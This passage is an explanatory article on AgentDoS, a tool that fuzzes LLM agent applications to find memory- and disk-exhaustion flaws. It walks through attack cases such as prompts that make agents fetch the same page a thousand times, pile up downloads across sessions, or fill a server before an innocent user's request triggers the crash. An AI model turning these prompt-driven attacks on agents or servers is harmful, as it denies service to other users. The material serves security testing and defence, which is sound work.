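# Fuzzing LLM agent applications with resource-consumption feedback

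## Agent applications, denial of service and fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating inputs, running the software on them repeatedly and watching for failures. An agent application is software built around a large language model (LLM) that turns the model's replies into actions such as downloading a file or querying a database. To fuzz an agent application with resource-consumption feedback, a tester sends it prompts, measures how much memory or disk space each one uses, and uses the measurements to choose which prompts to develop further. The tester aims to find, before an attacker does, the places where a single user could exhaust the server. The main worked example of the method is AgentDoS, a tool that Luo, Dai and colleagues present in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*.

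### One request, from prompt to stored file

Suppose a user asks the agent to fetch a report from a web address and summarise it. This request is the user prompt. The application sends it to the model together with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, including a list of the available tools and a brief description of each.

The model cannot download the file itself, so it returns text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies an argument, in this case "download" and the web address. The application parses the reply, looks up its own function of that name and makes the tool call by running the function on the address. The function fetches the file and writes it to the server's disk. In the simplified code that Luo and colleagues print, the application also appends the prompt and the model's reply to a list in memory as conversation history, so one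 short request leaves data both on disk and in memory.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same exchange from the model provider's side. The application sends a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes the code itself, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. By default the model determines how many tools to call and when, so one user prompt can set off a series of downloads. The guide also explains that the tool definitions end up in the system message. This matters for testing because the system message then contains a plain-language list of what the application can do.

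The model often runs on another company's machines. Providers such as OpenAI manage and isolate their own resources, so Luo and colleagues think it unlikely that one user's heavy use of the model would make the agent unavailable to others. They test the application code on the operator's server: the tools, the conversation history, the logs and the folder of downloaded files. They don't cover prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers, which are studied in a separate line of research.

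The model still matters to the tester because a chat user can reach the download function only through the tool the model selects. The same prompt may lead to different tool calls on different runs, so the software under test is less predictable than an ordinary program. In their experiments, Luo and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero, which reduces this variation but may not eliminate it.

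### Denial of service, and how researchers count flaws

The *denial of service (DoS)* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers both preventing authorised access to a resource and delaying time-critical operations. A server with no free memory or disk space denies or delays service to all its users. A flood of traffic is the familiar cause, but the flaws discussed here can be triggered by a single ordinary-looking request, one sentence long, that uses gigabytes on the server, or by a series of smaller requests whose leftover data accumulates.

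Whether such a weakness counts as a vulnerability depends partly on convention. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) advise against treating brute-force resource exhaustion as a vulnerability in the product, but they allow a product's failure to implement common defences to count as one. A download tool with no size limit fits the second description well. Reasonable assessors could disagree about a flaw that takes a thousand repeated chats to exploit.

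The same programme runs Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the catalogue that lists most publicly known flaws. A CVE identifier is a unique code for one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that the MITRE corporation and a network of authorised organisations assign these codes, and that the vendor of the affected software is often one of those organisations. The assigning body needs reasonable evidence that the flaw exists, and it should give separate codes to flaws that developers can fix independently. It can reserve a code while details are still missing or reject it later, and a vendor can dispute it. A published CVE record is therefore decent evidence that somebody other than the discoverer accepted the report. It does not measure severity, and a flaw without a code may still be awaiting assignment.

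Definitions of "zero-day vulnerability" differ on whether the flaw must have been exploited. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* reserves the term for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor can patch them. SNIA's *zero-day vulnerability*, from a storage-industry association's dictionary, covers any flaw the vendor did not know about, exploited or not. The 36 zero-days that AgentDoS found fit the SNIA definition. The researchers discovered them in their own local installations of open-source agents and reported them to the developers.

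Two ratios summarise how well a tool finds flaws. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of existing flaws that it reports:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

AgentDoS reported 36 flaws, and manual review confirmed all of them, so its precision is 100%. The researchers know of two more that it missed, so its recall is 36/38, or 94.7%. The precision figure is more trustworthy because anyone can check it by going through the reports. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the flaws in the software, which nobody has for a real application, and 38 is only the number known when the study ended.

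### The fuzzing loop on a six-line program

The word "fuzz" dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that produced streams of random characters as input for other programs. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, clarified the vocabulary that has developed since. A seed is an input that the fuzzer mutates, or changes, to make new inputs. On each round, the fuzzer selects a seed from its seed pool, mutates it, runs the program on the result, records what happened and updates the pool. It checks every run with an oracle, a rule that decides whether the run has exposed a flaw.

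The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* demonstrates the loop on a six-line function that fails on inputs beginning with "bad!". The function checks the first four characters in nested conditions, moving to the next character only if the current one matches, and raises an error if all four match. The oracle only checks whether the program raised the error. The only starting seed is "good". The mutator applies a few random edits at a time, each of which deletes a character, inserts one, or flips a single bit in a character's code.

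In one run the fuzzer got no feedback. It mutated "good" 30,000 times and never got beyond the second condition, because every attempt started again from the same word and had to get several characters right in one jump. In another run, also of 30,000 inputs, the fuzzer recorded which lines of the function each input had executed, and it added an input to the pool whenever that record was new. The pool grew like this:

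| Seed in the pool | Conditions it satisfies |
| --- | --- |
| good | none |
| bo | b |
| baof | b, a |
| bad4u | b, a, d |

Each new seed is a foothold for the next. (The printed run in fact stops one character short of the error, although the chapter's summary describes the fuzzer as having got there.)

The footholds greatly reduce the number of tries needed, because the fuzzer can find the correct characters one at a time instead of all at once. There are 95 printable characters, so a generator that picks four at random has about one chance in 81 million (95⁴) of producing "bad!". An idealised fuzzer that replaces one random position with one random character, and always continues from its best seed, needs about 4 × 95 = 380 tries for each correct character, or roughly 1,500 in all. The Fuzzing Book's version is slower than this ideal, partly because it divides its effort evenly among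 its seeds and partly because one bit flip can't turn every letter into every other ("g" and "b" differ in two bits).

A fuzzer's feedback signal is the information it records during a run. Here the signal was line coverage, but the same loop works with other signals. Manès and colleagues point out that the oracle can likewise enforce any security policy whose violation shows up in an execution. A fuzzer can therefore record memory use instead of executed lines, and its oracle can check whether the application still responds.

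Testers classify fuzzers by how much information about the program they use. A black-box fuzzer uses only the program's inputs and outputs, as in the run that got stuck on "good". A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals in full. Given the six-line function, it could treat the four conditions as equations and solve for "bad!" directly, but that kind of reasoning takes a lot of computation on large programs. A grey-box fuzzer uses partial information that it can collect with little overhead while the program runs. The best-known example, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), inserts a small counter after each branch in the code and otherwise runs the program at close to normal speed. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these classes are not sharp.

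AFL tries to cover the whole program. Directed grey-box fuzzing uses similarly light instrumentation to steer towards locations the tester chose in advance, usually by favouring inputs whose runs came closer to them. For resource exhaustion, these locations are sinks, the operations that store data in memory or write it to disk.

### Why flipping bits does not work on prompts

Suppose a tester wants to reach the downloader in an agent that has two tools, a calculator and a downloader, starting from the prompt "Calculate 1+1". Flipping the lowest bit of the first letter gives "Balculate 1+1", and flipping the second-lowest bit of the first digit gives "Calculate 3+1". A competent model will very probably read the first as a typing error and call the calculator, and it will call the calculator for the second too. To reach the downloader, random edits would have to replace the verb with one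 that means fetching and the sum with a working web address.

Unlike the six-line program, this agent provides no feedback for partial success. A string halfway between "Calculate" and "Download" is gibberish, and the application responds by running the calculator again or asking what the user meant. Neither response justifies keeping the string as a seed, so the fuzzer is back to searching blindly, over strings far longer than four characters.

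Liu, Zhang and colleagues made this objection a year before AgentDoS, in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, arguing that conventional fuzzers mutate bytes and cannot adjust what a prompt means. The two teams overlap, so their agreement alone is weak evidence. But a separate group, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), reached the same conclusion in *VeriGrey*, and one of its members, Marcel Böhme, was the lead author of the 2017 paper *Directed greybox fuzzing*. The group expects agents to reject prompts that conventional mutators have broken. That seems too strong for lightly damaged prompts, which current models usually handle as if they were intact, but a mutation the model ignores helps the tester no more than one that makes it reject the prompt. Luo and colleagues argue against conventional mutators without measuring how they perform. The rival tool in their evaluation also writes its prompts in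 natural language, so they did not test a bit-flipping fuzzer.

To expose the flaw, a prompt has to specify both which tool to use and a task that is large *for that tool*. A prompt that has the downloader fetch a page of a few kilobytes runs the relevant code but does not overload the server, while a request for a very long essay keeps the model busy for minutes without using the downloader at all. For a downloader, the size that matters is that of the file, and for a database tool it is the number of rows that a query returns. Random character edits cannot track either quantity, but a language model given the tool's name, its description and the surrounding code can make a fair guess at both.

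AgentDoS is a directed grey-box fuzzer that analyses an agent application's source code to find the sinks, then has a language model write and rewrite prompts aimed at each one. It scores every prompt on how close it came to the sink and how much memory or disk space it consumed. Luo and colleagues, a team of nine at Fudan University in Shanghai, one of whom also works at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Five of the nine had worked on AgentFuzz, the tool that *Make Agent Defeat Agent* describes. AgentFuzz looks for taint-style vulnerabilities, in which unchecked user input reaches a dangerous operation such as code execution. Triggering one only requires getting the right text to the right function. Exhausting a server also requires consuming enough of its resources, and that consumption can build up over one exchange, a chat session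 or the whole life of the installation, depending on when the application releases what it has stored.

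## Resource-exhaustion flaws and how long an agent keeps what it stores

An agent application has a resource-exhaustion flaw if a user with ordinary access can make it consume memory or disk space until it stops serving other users. Ordinary access means being able to open a chat and send prompts. Attacks that require control of the server do not count, because someone with that control can fill the disk whether or not the software has a flaw. A prompt that only breaks the sender's own chat does not count either.

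Luo and colleagues use a similar threat model. They assume that the developers are honest, that nobody has tampered with the server, and that the attacker is a remote user who sends prompts in the normal way, for instance through a public web page. Like any other user, the attacker can start new sessions and include web addresses in prompts, including the address of a file the attacker hosts. The attacker does not need to trick the model, because a request to download and summarise a file looks harmless and usually is. Some developers instruct the model to check code for malicious intent before the application runs it, but a plain download would pass that check.

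The threat model does not specify whether users have to log in or how many requests the operator allows per hour. These details affect the risk because more people can exploit a flaw on a public demonstration page than the same flaw in a staff-only internal tool.

### Two root causes

Luo and colleagues trace the flaws to mismanaged lifetimes and missing size limits. A lifetime is mismanaged when the application keeps data longer than it needs it. Size limits are often present but incomplete. For example, a download tool may limit the size of each file while nothing checks how much space the server has left.

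An application can run out of resources if a single exchange can grow without limit, even if it deletes everything after each exchange. It will also run out eventually if it keeps every file it accepts, even if it accepts only small ones.

### Three lifetimes

Short-lived resources are memory or disk space that the application releases when a single exchange with the agent ends. Long-lived resources stay occupied until the chat session ends. The application never releases full-lifecycle resources, so they stay occupied until somebody intervenes.

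How long the agent keeps stored data determines what an attacker has to do. Let F be the free space at the start, p the most space one exchange occupies while it runs, and r the amount it leaves behind.

- Short-lived: r is zero, so the thousandth prompt finds as much free space as the first did. A single exchange has to use everything, which requires p ≥ F.
- Long-lived: n exchanges in the same session leave n × r behind, and the server runs out when n × r ≥ F.
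- Full-lifecycle: the condition is again n × r ≥ F, but n now counts every exchange in every session since somebody last cleaned the server.

Suppose F is 4 GB and each exchange leaves 40 MB behind. The hundredth exchange then exhausts the server. A limit of 50 exchanges per session caps long-lived data at 2 GB, but it doesn't stop full-lifecycle data from reaching 4 GB, because the user can open a second session and continue.

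These conditions assume that exchanges happen one at a time. Ten exchanges running at once can fill the free space if each takes up a tenth of it, so an application that survives any single prompt may still fail when it handles several at once. Luo and colleagues do not pursue this case.

| Lifetime | When the application releases the data | What exhausts the server | Flaws AgentDoS found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
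| Short-lived | End of the exchange | One prompt | 17 (11 memory, 6 disk) |
| Long-lived | End of the session | One long session | 5 (all memory) |
| Full-lifecycle | Never | Many sessions | 14 (all disk) |

Full-lifecycle storage is the least common of the three types but has the highest rate of flaws. In the 20 agents, AgentDoS marked 1,566 places in the code as potentially vulnerable with short-lived data, 286 with long-lived data and 173 with full-lifecycle data. Dividing the number of flaws in each group by these totals gives rates of about 1%, 2% and 8%. The testing may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to write a prompt that stores a little data each time than one that exhausts a resource at once.

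### Repeated page loads in one exchange

One of the short-lived flaws is in the web page loader of an agent with more than 80,000 stars on GitHub. Luo and colleagues withhold the agent's name. The model supplies a list of addresses, and the loader fetches each page in turn and adds its content to a list in memory, even when it has just fetched the same page.

The list is a local variable, so Python frees its memory only when the function returns, after every page has loaded. One prompt can make it load the same page a thousand times. The researchers gave each agent 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space unless its documentation specified a different minimum. With 4 GB, a thousand copies of a 4 MB page would take up all the memory. Skipping duplicate addresses would block this request but not a list of a thousand different pages, so the component also needs a limit on the total it loads.

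### A chat history that the model does not receive

Another agent, with more than 35,000 stars, keeps its chat history in memory. After each exchange it appends the user's message, the model's plan and the tool's output to a list, which it clears when the session ends. One of its tools searches a database. If a user repeatedly asks for the full contents of a 10 MB table, each exchange adds 10 MB to the list, and 400 exchanges fill 4 GB.

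By default, this agent sends none of the stored history back to the model, which removes an accidental safeguard. A model can accept only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If an agent resends the history, the session stops working when the history outgrows the window. This happens long before memory runs out, because even a million-token window holds only about 4 MB of English text, a thousandth of the server's memory. Luo and colleagues found one storage site in another sample that was safe for this reason. This agent has no such limit, so the stored history can grow until the session ends or the memory runs out.

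(The simplified code in the paper would not behave like this. It selects the last k records with a Python slice that starts at minus k, and when k is zero that slice returns the entire list. The real application presumably handles zero separately, and its developers did confirm the flaw.)

### Downloads that stay on the disk

The full-lifecycle example is an agent that downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. It saves them in the session's folder and never deletes the files. A session ends after about ten messages, and each download has a 30-second timeout.

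Luo and colleagues estimate that the timeout limits a file to about 300 MB, which implies a connection of 10 MB per second. An empty 10 GB disk has room for 10,000 / 300 = 33.3 such files, so the 34th download fills it, after 17 minutes at 30 seconds per download. The message limit makes little difference, because a new session resets the count without deleting the old files. In the printed code, a second download with the same file name overwrites the first within a session, but each session has its own folder, so 34 sessions can leave 34 copies of one file.

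The real protection is weaker still, because the timeout in the example does not limit the total download time. The example downloads files with Requests, a Python library whose documentation, reproduced in Montanaro (2017), *requests.{get,post} timeout*, defines the read timeout as the number of seconds the client waits between bytes from the server. Another message in the same mailing-list discussion confirms that Requests has no setting for the total time. A file that keeps arriving steadily can therefore take an hour to download and be any size. Even with a true 30-second cut-off, the amount downloaded would depend on the connection speed. At one gigabit per second, 30 seconds is enough for 3.75 GB, and three files of that size would fill the disk.

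The same code also loads the whole file into memory before writing it to disk, so a single very large file would exhaust 4 GB of memory before reaching the disk. One download thus creates a short-lived copy in memory and a full-lifecycle copy on disk, and a developer has to limit both.

### What agents keep data for

To find out why agents keep data, Luo and colleagues examined the five best-known applications in their set. They spent about 12 hours reading the documentation and the code around 148 places that store long-lived or full-lifecycle data.

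| Lifetime | Purpose | Share of sites with that lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-lived | Initialising the session, such as its system prompt and tools | 36.7% |
| Long-lived | Logs of the session's state, such as which components have run | 35.9% |
| Long-lived | Conversation context for the model | 27.4% |
| Full-lifecycle | Developers' operational logs | 62.1% |
| Full-lifecycle | Files that tools downloaded | 37.9% |

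These are shares of places in the code, not bytes. One download site can write gigabytes in a few minutes, while a log may grow by a few lines per exchange. The full-lifecycle figures are also based on few cases. The five agents with the most stars have 148 sites of these two kinds, 29 of them full-lifecycle, so the 37.9% probably represents 11 download sites.

The developers keep so much because they cannot tell what the agent will need. In a conventional program, the developer decides in advance which step uses which file. In an agent, the model's output determines this during the task, and a user may ask about a document ten messages after the agent downloaded it. Deleting the document early would break the conversation, and a tight size limit could stop a literature review halfway through.

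This is a good reason to keep conversation context and, at least during a session, downloaded files, but it does not justify keeping files forever after the user has left. It is also a poor explanation for the logs, which make up more than a third of the long-lived sites and most of the full-lifecycle ones. The application does not send the session logs to the model, so a developer could cap their size and discard the oldest entries without affecting the agent's work. Initialisation data probably matters least, since a user has little influence over the size of a system prompt or tool list.

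### How OWASP and CWE classify the flaw

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. The entry closest to resource exhaustion is *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is a run of the model that produces output. The entry includes denial of service, ruinous bills and the theft of a model by copying its behaviour.

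The download case fits this definition badly, because 34 short replies from a model are hardly excessive and the damage comes from the files. The scenario of an oversized input driving up an application's memory use is a closer match. Several of OWASP's recommended remedies would also help, including monitoring each user's consumption and limiting the number of queued actions. A rate limit would help less, because most would allow 34 requests spread over a day.

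OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, and its definition still centres on uncontrolled inferences. A team that follows the definition literally might count model calls without checking the download folder. Excessive Agency, now in third place, is another possible category for the flaw. It covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, and one of its causes is giving the model tools that can do more than they need to. An unlimited downloader is arguably such a tool, although the model's output in this case is just what the user asked for.

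The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is more precise. It catalogues types of mistake, whereas each CVE record describes a specific vulnerability. MITRE's *CWE-400*, "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption", covers products that do not properly control how they allocate and maintain a limited resource, a weakness MITRE notes is often prevalent in AI products. All 36 flaws fit this description, but MITRE discourages assigning CWE-400 to real vulnerabilities because people tend to use it for anything that exhausts a resource, without identifying the underlying mistake.

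Two narrower MITRE entries correspond to the two root causes. *CWE-770* covers products that allocate a resource with no intended restriction on size or number. One of its examples, a server that writes whatever a client sends to a file of unlimited size, closely resembles the download tool. The entry is also in the 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. *CWE-772* covers products that fail to release a resource when they no longer need it.

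The page loader belongs under CWE-770 alone, since it releases its memory promptly. The download tool belongs under both CWE-770 and CWE-772. The chat history has no size limit, so CWE-770 applies. Whether CWE-772 also applies is debatable, because that depends on when the application stops needing the data, which developers say they cannot predict. Logs have a separate entry, CWE-779, "Logging of Excessive Data".

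### Memory leaks, processor exhaustion and taint-style flaws

In the strict sense, a memory leak occurs when a program loses every reference to some memory without freeing it. Garbage collection largely prevents this, and the copy of *CWE-772* hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, recommends languages that have it. AgentDoS analyses programs written in Python, which has it. But the collector frees only data that the program can no longer reach, and the chat history remains reachable throughout the session, so a leak detector that searches for unreachable memory would not flag it. Some engineers also use "leak" for reachable data that a program has stopped using, and in that looser sense the chat history may count. The page loader retains nothing, and the collector does not delete files.

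Most earlier research on detecting denial of service concerns processor exhaustion, according to Luo and colleagues. A typical case is a text-matching rule that takes an extremely long time on certain inputs. The server returns to its earlier speed once the slow computation ends or the operator stops it. Restarting the application also clears its memory, but it does not free a full disk. All 14 full-lifecycle flaws concern the disk, so restarting a failing service will not fix them.

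Taint-style vulnerabilities, the kind AgentFuzz looks for, also depend on unchecked input, but they do harm through what the input contains, which a filter may be able to detect. Resource exhaustion depends on the amount of data instead. A file's address doesn't indicate whether the file is 50 KB or 50 GB, so the application has to measure the data as it arrives.

### Borderline cases

Heavy use can exhaust a server without any attacker. If a researcher asks an agent to collect 200 papers of 5 MB each, they take up 1 GB, and ten such requests fill a 10 GB disk if the application never deletes anything. The definition does not depend on intent, so this is the same flaw that an attacker would exploit. It would not be a flaw if the application limited each user to 1 GB, refused the 201st paper and continued to serve everyone else. However, it is difficult to choose a limit that leaves room for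 real work.

With full-lifecycle data, better hardware only postpones the failure. Filling a 1 TB disk would take 3,334 of the 300 MB downloads, or about 28 hours at 30 seconds each. Developers have a stronger case for blaming a small server when the data is short-lived. If an application limits each exchange to 5 GB of memory, one prompt can crash a 4 GB server but not a 64 GB one, and the fault lies partly with whoever chose the server. MITRE recognises this situation, listing operation with "lower resource limits than expected" among the ways the weakness arises.

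Luo and colleagues gave each agent the minimum hardware that its documentation required. This seems fair, because a developer who says that 4 GB is enough should expect people to run the software on 4 GB. For agents without a stated minimum, they used the minimum for Dify, another agent in the set. The objection is stronger for those agents, since their developers had not said that this hardware was enough.

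The user whose request brings the server down may also be innocent. An attacker can fill the server almost to its limit and then stop. When the next person downloads an ordinary file, the application fails, and the operator sees that person's request at the moment of failure. Luo and colleagues call this re-delegating the attack. It works only if the attacker's data is still on the server when the other person's request arrives, so short-lived resources allow it only while the attacker's exchange is still running. An operator needs a record of how much each user's data occupies to find the cause, because the size of the last request is of little help.

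Testers face the same problem when they send many prompts without restarting the application, since the prompt that makes it fail may be harmless by itself. According to MITRE, a crash that testers can't reliably reproduce from a single test case may be a sign of resource exhaustion. AgentDoS therefore reports the complete sequence of prompts for long-lived and full-lifecycle flaws, and only the last prompt for short-lived ones.

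## Finding the code to aim at

The 20 agents in the AgentDoS study contain about a million lines of code, and every test prompt requires at least one call to a language model. AgentDoS therefore first uses static analysis, which examines source code without running it, to list the places where a user might make the application store too much. It then fuzzes those places one at a time.

### Distance to a target

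Steering a fuzzer towards chosen places in the code is useful when the tester already suspects something, such as a recent change. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Pham and colleagues, 2017) introduced AFLGo, a tool that adds this ability to AFL. One of the paper's examples is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that leaked private data. The change that introduced the flaw added a little over 500 lines to a library of almost half a million. AFLGo exposed Heartbleed in 19 minutes on average when aimed at the changed code.

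AFLGo steers by distance. It starts from the program's call graph, a map of which function calls which, and counts the fewest calls that lead from each function to the target. Suppose an image viewer has four functions, each of which calls the next: `open_file`, `read_header`, `decode_image` and `copy_pixels`. The tester suspects the last one. A damaged file may get no further than the first function, while a better one gets deeper, and averaging the distances of all the functions that ran gives each file a score:

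| Last function reached | Its distance from the target | Average over the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `open_file` | 3 | 3 |
| `read_header` | 2 | 2.5 |
| `decode_image` | 1 | 2 |
| `copy_pixels` (target) | 0 | 1.5 |

The actual calculation is finer-grained and averages distances over basic blocks, which are stretches of code without a branch. A block in the target location has distance 0, and a block that calls a function on the way to the target gets ten times that function's distance. Other blocks get a value based on how far they are from such a call.

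With several targets, AFLGo adds up the reciprocals of the distances and inverts the sum. A function one call from one target and three from another gets 1 / (1/1 + 1/3) = 3/4, while a function two calls from both gets 1 / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1. An ordinary average would be 2 in both cases, so it would not favour the function that is nearly at a target. (The paper calls its formula a harmonic mean. A true harmonic mean would also multiply by the number of targets, giving 1.5 and 2, but the order here is the same.)

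AFLGo uses the scores to decide how many new inputs to make from each seed. At first it ignores distance, because the nearest seed may be on a route that no input can complete. It then gradually favors closer seeds, until the closest get up to 32 times as many mutations as AFL would give them and the farthest get 1/32 as many. Because it calculates the distances when it compiles the program, it only has to add them up during a run and can still test several thousand inputs per second.

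### Does aiming help when each test is slow?

In the original experiments, AFLGo reached its targets 3 to 11 times faster than AFL in the image library LibPNG, and 1.5 to 2 times faster in Binutils, a set of programming tools. But AFL is now old. For *LIBAFLGO* (2025), Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues rebuilt AFLGo and two later directed fuzzers, Hawkeye and DAFL, on top of LibAFL, a modern undirected fuzzer. They ran the fuzzers on 40 combinations of a known bug and a test program, 16 times each for up to 24 hours, and included the program's build time in their measurements.

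None of the directed fuzzers beat plain LibAFL overall. AFLGo's method was significantly faster on one bug and significantly slower on six. About half of those slowdowns are unimportant, because LibAFL found the bugs so quickly that a few extra seconds of build time made the difference. For one of the other bugs, in a sound-file library, the median time to find it rose from 25 minutes to 2.5 hours, apparently because using distance as a guide misdirected the fuzzer. Hawkeye's heavier analysis raised the build time for OpenSSL from 14 seconds to about two hours, and a directed fuzzer usually has to rebuild the program for every new target.

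Much of this objection depends on speed. A fuzzer that runs 3,000 inputs a second gets through 3.6 million in 20 minutes, so it can waste many of them, and any technique that slows it down has to make up for the inputs lost. AgentDoS allows at most 20 minutes per sink, which is enough for 120 prompts if each takes ten seconds. Calculating a distance adds almost nothing to a ten-second test, and avoiding even 50 useless prompts saves a large part of the available time. Geretto and colleagues warn that slow fuzzers make heavyweight techniques "look good". They are criticising needlessly slow test set-ups, but tests of an agent are slow because model calls are slow. The build-time objection is also weaker, since AgentDoS can analyse an agent once for all its sinks.

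The doubts about distance itself do carry over. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Distance Metric in Guiding Directed Grey-box Fuzzing*, compared several distance metrics on six known vulnerabilities and found little difference between the metrics. They suspect that none reflects how hard a flaw is to trigger. *BullsEye* (2026) notes that AFLGo's measure is purely structural, so a function one call away gets the same distance whether the condition in between is trivial or nearly impossible to satisfy. *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (2025) adds that static analysis counts many routes that the program never takes when the flaw occurs.

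Liu and colleagues tested this more directly for agents with AgentFuzz, AgentDoS's predecessor. It found 26 flaws when it chose seeds at random, 27 when it chose them by distance alone, and 34 when it also used a language model's judgement of how well the prompt matched the target. One extra flaw is very weak evidence that distance helps. However, even the random version started from prompts written for a particular sink, so all three versions were directed in a broader sense. An undirected fuzzer would write a demanding prompt for every tool in the system prompt and watch the server's memory and disk. Neither team tested one, so the advantage of aiming at individual sinks is plausible but unmeasured.

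### The list of sinks

AgentDoS searches the code for a fixed list of operations that Luo and colleagues drew up in advance:

| Kind of sink | Operations on the list | Resource |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container insertions | Adding items to Python lists, sets and dictionaries | Memory |
| Parsers | BeautifulSoup and html5lib, which turn web pages into data structures | Memory |
| Network fetches | Requests made with requests, urllib3, aiohttp or httpx | Memory |
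| File writes | `write` and `writelines`, in Python itself and in aiofiles | Disk |

The list includes containers because they can grow without limit while holding a user's data, and parsers because a deeply nested page can take up far more memory than you would expect from its size.

The list determines what code AgentDoS can target, and it has gaps. It contains no database writes, so an agent that saves every upload in a database could fill its disk without using a listed disk operation. For dictionaries it includes only the `update` method, although programmers more often add an entry by assigning to a key. The list as printed would not cover the download tool from the previous section either, because the listed file class handles text and the tool opens its file in binary mode. AgentDoS did find that flaw, so it must use a broader rule than the printed list.

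### Tracing callers and assigning lifetimes

AgentDoS runs its searches with CodeQL, GitHub's engine for querying source code like a database. It starts at each sink and finds the function that contains it, then that function's callers, then their callers, until there are no more. Each path it traces is a call chain, so a sink with several callers has several chains.

AgentDoS keeps the class and method names along each chain and the code of the function that contains the sink. A language model later uses them to infer what kind of request would reach the sink. Operations on an object's own data are handled differently. If a session object appends to its own history, for example, AgentDoS records the place where other code calls the session, because the code around that call gives the model more information about the operation's purpose.

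To decide how long the stored data lasts, AgentDoS compares the sink with two parts of the application: the code that handles one exchange and the code that deletes a chat session. For memory, it applies these rules:

- If the function that contains the operation also creates the variable, the data is short-lived, because Python can free it when the function ends.
- If a global variable refers to the data and deleting the session gives that variable a new value, the data is long-lived.
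- If neither applies, the data is full-lifecycle.

For disk space, it follows the file's path:

- If later code in the same exchange deletes the file, the data is short-lived.
- If only the session-deletion code deletes it, the data is long-lived.
- If nothing deletes it, the data is full-lifecycle.

Because these rules are simple, they can fail in predictable ways. The first memory rule would classify a list as short-lived even if the function that creates and fills it returns it to a caller that keeps it for the whole session. A deletion command may also never run, for example because an error ends the exchange first. When the analysis is inconclusive, often because the application assembles the file path while it runs, the researchers run the agent to check.

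### Two filters

Most operations that store data are harmless, so AgentDoS applies two filters before it starts fuzzing.

One filter keeps only operations that a user can influence. It uses taint analysis, which marks data from outside the program and follows it through the code. A parser or file write passes if any argument of the surrounding function can reach it. An insertion into short-lived memory must also be in a loop whose number of repetitions depends on the input, since a single insertion adds only one item. An insertion into memory that outlasts the exchange passes if any input reaches it, because repeated prompts can add items just as a loop would.

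The analysis stays inside one function and treats that function's arguments as if a user could control them. Luo and colleagues chose this to keep the analysis manageable on large programs. It also avoids having to trace data through the model. In a download request, the web address passes from the user into a prompt, through the model, and back into the program as a tool argument. According to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), CodeQL and the similar tool Semgrep treat a model's reply as opaque and lose any flow of data through it. They would therefore not connect the address to the user. *Sightline* (2026) also describes the opposite choice, marking the entire reply as suspect whatever went into the prompt.

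Assuming that users control every argument produces many false leads. Luo and colleagues read the code around 103 sinks that AgentDoS had not reported as vulnerable and concluded that a user could not control the operation at 98 of them.

The other filter looks backwards from the sink for a condition that checks the size of the data, and AgentDoS drops the sink if that check can stop the operation. This seems too lenient when the application never deletes what it stores. AgentDoS would treat a tool that rejected files over 100 MB as safe, although 100 files just under that limit would almost fill a 10 GB disk.

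The download tool shows how the steps fit together:

1. The sink is the line that writes the downloaded file to disk.
2. Its immediate context is a class called `Download`, with a method called `run`, which makes the purpose obvious.
3. No later code deletes the file, and starting a new session leaves it in place, so the data is full-lifecycle.
4. The web address is an argument of the function and determines what the tool writes, so the sink passes the input filter.
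5. The code has a timeout but no check on size, so the sink stays on the list.

The conversation history in the same program is labeled long-lived instead, because a new session replaces the global variable that held the old one, which lets Python free the memory.

### 2,025 candidates

This process left 2,025 candidate sites in the 20 agents, roughly one for every 500 lines of code. Of these, 77.3% were short-lived, 14.1% long-lived and 8.5% full-lifecycle (the paper reports 8.6%, presumably to make the total 100%).

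The number of candidates is a poor predictor of how many flaws an agent has. AutoGPT had 30 candidates and seven confirmed flaws, while Bisheng had 267 candidates and no confirmed flaws. Overall, AgentDoS could demonstrate a flaw for about one candidate in 56.

To check the lifetimes, Luo and colleagues took a random 5% of the sites in each group, ran the applications and recorded when the data disappeared. The static analysis was right in 95.2% of cases. The sample had only about 100 sites, so about five were wrong, and the true accuracy could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. The figure for full-lifecycle data is much less certain because the sample can have included only about nine such sites. They monitored the data with Python's `weakref` module, which tracks objects in memory but not files, and they do not explain how they checked the disk sites.

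AgentDoS can miss a flaw if it misclassifies how long data lasts. It sends prompts for long-lived data within one session and starts a new session each time for the other two kinds. If it misclassifies long-lived data as short-lived, each new session may clear the memory that the test was supposed to fill.

People still do part of the work:

- They write and maintain the list of sinks.
- For each agent, they find the web entry points that receive prompts and delete sessions.
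- They find the agent's startup function and insert the monitoring code there.
- They settle the lifetimes that the static analysis cannot determine.
- They prepare the test files that the fuzzer asks agents to process.
- They review the final reports.

Luo and colleagues say that finding the entry points and inserting the monitoring code takes under ten minutes per agent. They give no time for settling the doubtful lifetimes, which could take longer in an agent with hundreds of candidates.

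### Why indirect calls break the call graph

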